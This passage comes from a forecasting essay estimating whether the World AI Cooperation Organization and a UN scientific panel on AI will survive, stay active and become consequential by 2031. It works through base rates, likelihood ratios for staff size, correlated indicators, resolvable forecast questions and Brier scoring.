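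Tripling the risk of death changes the forecast by about one percentage point, so better survival data would do little to improve it, even though survival is the best-studied stage. A count of how many young, active bodies change what governments do would help far more.

### Updating on the size of the staff

Suppose WAICO passes 50 permanent staff at the end of 2029. The research on secretariats gives several likelihood ratios for survival, depending on which figures a forecaster trusts.

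In the published tally of Correlates of War bodies, 120 of the 394 surviving bodies were large (30%), compared with 6 of the 140 that had died (4%), a ratio of about 7. Adding the five deaths of major bodies that researchers later found by hand reduces the ratio to 4. Hazard ratios from Debre and Dijkstra can also be converted, assuming that a quarter of bodies are large and that 10% of all bodies end without a successor within twenty years.

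| Basis for the estimate | Likelihood ratio | Chance of ending without a successor within 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| No information about staff | 1 | 10% |
| Weak end of the hazard-ratio range (0.80) | 1.2 | 8.5% |
| Main hazard ratio (0.23) | 3.6 | 3% |
| Tally with five deaths added | 4.0 | 2.7% |
| Published tally | 7.1 | 1.5% |

For example, a 90% chance of avoiding such an end is odds of 9 to 1. Multiplying those odds by a ratio of 4 gives 36 to 1, or a 2.7% chance of ending that way.

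Staying below 50 is weaker evidence, because most surviving bodies are small too. In the tally with the added deaths, 70% of surviving bodies were small, compared with 92% of those that had died. This ratio of 0.76 raises the chance of ending from 10% to about 13%.

#### A ratio for young bodies

All of these ratios use staff numbers recorded late in a body's life, so the ratio for young bodies could be quite different. A researcher could estimate it from existing records:

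1. List every body that began work between 1950 and 1994, including those that closed quickly.
2. Find the number of permanent staff in the third year, using old editions of the *Yearbook of International Organizations* and annual reports.
3. Record whether each body still existed, and whether it was active, ten and twenty years after it began.
4. Divide the share of survivors that had passed 50 staff by the share of the others that had.

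How a researcher treats missing records could change the answer considerably. Suppose 70 bodies survived and 30 ended. Of the survivors, 21 were large, 42 were small and 7 left no record. Of the bodies that ended, 3 were large, 17 were small and 10 left no record. If the researcher leaves out the missing cases, the share of large bodies is 2.2 times as high among survivors as among bodies that ended. Counting the missing cases as small raises that ratio to 3.0, so the researcher should report both figures.

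Until someone does this, 2 is a cautious guess for a body in its third year. It would cut the twenty-year chance of ending without a successor from 10% to about 5%.

#### From survival to activity

None of those survival ratios changes the 2031 forecast much, because WAICO is already very likely to survive that long if it opens. A ratio comparing active bodies with dormant ones would be more useful. A researcher could estimate it by combining Gray's coding for each organisation and year with staff records.

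For now a forecaster has to try several values. If WAICO had 50 staff at the end of 2029, it would certainly have opened, and its chance of surviving the next two years would be about 98%. With the chance of being consequential if active still at 25%, the overall forecast would be:

- 14% if staff size says nothing about activity (a ratio of 1)
- 17% with a ratio of 1.5
- 20% with a ratio of 3

A ratio of 1.5 seems reasonable. The Arab Maghreb Union has had about 50 staff while dormant, and China could pay for 50 people at WAICO even if no other member cared about it.

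### Why staff, money and members overlap

Multiplying by separate ratios for a large staff, sound finances and many members would count much of the same evidence three times, because governments that value a body tend to provide all three.

Suppose half of all new bodies have committed members. Those bodies have an 80% chance of being active and an 80% chance of showing each of three signs: a large staff, sound finances and many members. The other half have a 36% chance of being active and a 20% chance of showing each sign. Overall, 58% of the bodies are active, as in Gray's data.

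One of these signs raises the chance that a body is active from 58% to 71%, which is a likelihood ratio of about 1.8. A body with all three signs has a 79% chance of being active, not the 89% that multiplying the odds by 1.8 three times would give. More signs of this kind could never raise the chance above 80%, because they show only that the members are committed, and a fifth of the bodies with committed members are not active.

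The overlap could be even greater at WAICO. China could pay for the staff, cover most of the budget and persuade friendly governments to join, in which case all three signs would reflect one country's decision. The other members paying their dues in full would add more evidence, particularly if they kept paying after the first year. A forecaster should choose the most informative sign from each group of signs with a shared cause, and give the others little or no extra weight.

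### A body without a treaty

The UN's scientific panel on AI needs no ratifications and is already working, so its forecast starts with its chance of survival. If the panel, as an emanation (a body created by another intergovernmental body), has twice WAICO's 3.6% risk of ending within five years, its risk is about 7%. Its early reports suggest that it has a better chance of staying active than an average body, perhaps 75%.

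The last stage is again the hardest. The climate and biodiversity panels both became consequential, but people remember them partly for that reason. If an active scientific panel has a 35% chance of becoming consequential, the overall chance is about 24% (0.93 × 0.75 × 0.35).

The panel's forecast is higher than WAICO's 13%, even though the panel is more likely to close. But this is only weak evidence that the panel has better prospects, because the last two inputs are judgements, and using WAICO's 25% for the final stage would reduce the panel's forecast to 17%.

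### Questions with clear answers

A forecast is hard to check unless it specifies a date, a source and what counts as success. The source matters because datasets can miss long interruptions. Gray points out that an organisation of Central American states folded after 1973 and re-emerged under another name in 1993. One dataset recorded it as existing continuously from 1951 to 1992, so using that dataset to check whether the organisation still existed would have given the wrong answer for almost twenty years.

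These questions are specific enough to score. The chances for the fourth and fifth come from the calculation above, and the others are judgements.

| Question | Deadline | Source | Chance of yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the WAICO agreement in force? | 31 December 2027 | Notice from China's foreign ministry or the UN treaty collection | 90% |
| Have at least 20 states ratified or accepted it? | 31 December 2029 | The same, checked against national gazettes | 50% |
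| Does WAICO have at least 50 permanent staff, not counting secondees? | 31 December 2029 | Its annual report or accounts | 30% |
| Is WAICO active? | 31 December 2031 | Council records and published output | 53% |
| Is WAICO active and consequential? | 31 December 2031 | Laws, budgets and procurement rules of its members | 13% |
| Has the UN General Assembly appointed a second scientific panel on AI? | 31 December 2029 | General Assembly records | 88% |

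The fourth and fifth questions need further rules. WAICO could count as active if its Council met in full during 2031 and WAICO itself produced output under at least two of its listed functions that year. Courses run by a Chinese ministry would not count as WAICO's output.

WAICO could count as consequential if it is active and at least three member governments other than China have changed a law, budget or procurement rule because of its standards, money or advice. Each government's own documents would have to cite WAICO as a reason for the change. Two people who made no forecast should decide unclear cases. If no such evidence is public by 31 March 2032, the answer should be no.

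These rules could miss influence that governments prefer not to acknowledge. They also don't measure safety. According to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), the agreement aims to ensure that AI is "beneficial, safe and fair", but WAICO could meet the rules through training and procurement alone. A forecast about safety would need a separate question.

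#### Scoring the forecasts

The Brier score, a common way to score a forecast, is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), so lower is better. A 13% forecast scores 0.02 if the answer is no and 0.76 if it is yes. A forecaster can't tell from one question whether a method works, since events with a 13% chance do happen, and would need to apply the same method to dozens of bodies.

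Some experimental evidence supports starting from base rates. In *Developing expert political judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) tested a training course lasting less than an hour over four years of geopolitical forecasting tournaments. The course taught people to look for comparable past cases, among other things, and improved their Brier scores by 6% to 11%. The experiment did not isolate the effect of base rates. Most of the questions also closed within months, so the results are weaker evidence for a five-year forecast.

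### What to check after one, three and five years

| When | Encouraging signs | Warning signs |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | The agreement is in force, a head is in office, and the Council has approved a budget | Chinese officials still do most of the work, or only three or four states have joined |
| End of 2029 | Members other than China pay most of what they owe, and WAICO fills its approved posts | Payments fall, or members send fewer and more junior delegates |
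| End of 2031 | Governments use its standards or advice in their own decisions | It reports meetings and courses but can't name a policy that changed |

The signs for 2027 mainly show whether WAICO has opened, so they should have little effect on the estimate that it will be consequential.

The 2029 signs are more useful. According to Gray, failing organisations run short of money as members stop paying dues, and their meetings draw fewer and lower-ranking delegates. Accounts and attendance lists would show these changes well before a formal decision to close. A forecaster should compare later Council meetings with the second one, not with the launch.

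China's five-year training pledge will be due by 2031. Meeting it would be evidence about WAICO only if WAICO had organised many of the courses or other members had helped to pay for them.

### Does AI move too fast for historical rates?

Most of the bodies behind these base rates worked in fields that changed much more slowly than AI. An AI body could spend three years agreeing on a standard for a type of model that companies no longer use by then. Rapid change in its field helped to end the Intergovernmental Bureau for Informatics, which closed in 1988 despite having had a large staff.

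But the rates mainly describe how governments behave. Governments still have to ratify agreements, approve budgets and settle disputes, and progress in AI does not necessarily speed this up. China took 113 days to ratify the WAICO agreement, which is quick but not unprecedented. Even if rapid change tripled WAICO's risk of ending, the forecast would fall only from 13% to 12%.

The objection is more serious for the last two stages. Rapid progress could make WAICO's output obsolete and so lower its chance of being active and useful. Rapid progress could also cause an emergency that leads governments to give an existing body new powers, as happened with nuclear inspections after the discovery of Iraq's weapons programme. It is hard to say which effect is larger, so it is better to widen the range for the last stage, perhaps to 5–50%. With the other inputs unchanged, the forecast would then be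 between 3% and 26%.

AI could also make some indicators less reliable. AI systems can now do much of a secretariat's routine work, such as translating and preparing meetings, so a secretariat of 25 might have as much time for policy as one of 50 used to. Staff numbers would still show how much governments were willing to pay for, but the old staffing threshold could be too high.

### Did 2025 and 2026 break the pattern?

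The United States is leaving 66 bodies, and core contributions to the UN system fell by 27% in 2025. Most of the survival data end before 2017, so they can't show whether organisations now close more often. An average across past periods could also be a poor guide to the next one, because Eilstrup-Sangiovanni found no single dominant cause of organisational death, and the causes seem to change over time.

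Still, the historical data include worse crises than the present one. During the 1990s, 18% of existing organisations died. At that rate, WAICO's five-year risk would be 9% and the overall forecast 12%. In 1939–1949, 55% of young bodies died. At that rate, the risk would be about 33% and the forecast 9%.

Predictions of a general collapse are not new. In 2020 Debre and Dijkstra described many international institutions as being in "survival mode", and listed American hostility, withdrawals and new institutions founded by emerging powers among the pressures. They also described how UNESCO adapted after the United States stopped contributing in 2011, with the agency's staff taking a leading part in dealing with the budget crisis. But UNESCO was large and established, so a new organisation might not cope as well.

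The recent cuts also affect AI bodies differently. The scientific panel relies on the UN system, which is short of money, so it is probably less likely to stay active than it would have been in 2023. WAICO has no American money to lose, and rivalry with the United States gives China a reason to support it. The same rivalry makes American membership less likely, which limits how much WAICO could influence the companies that build most of the leading models.
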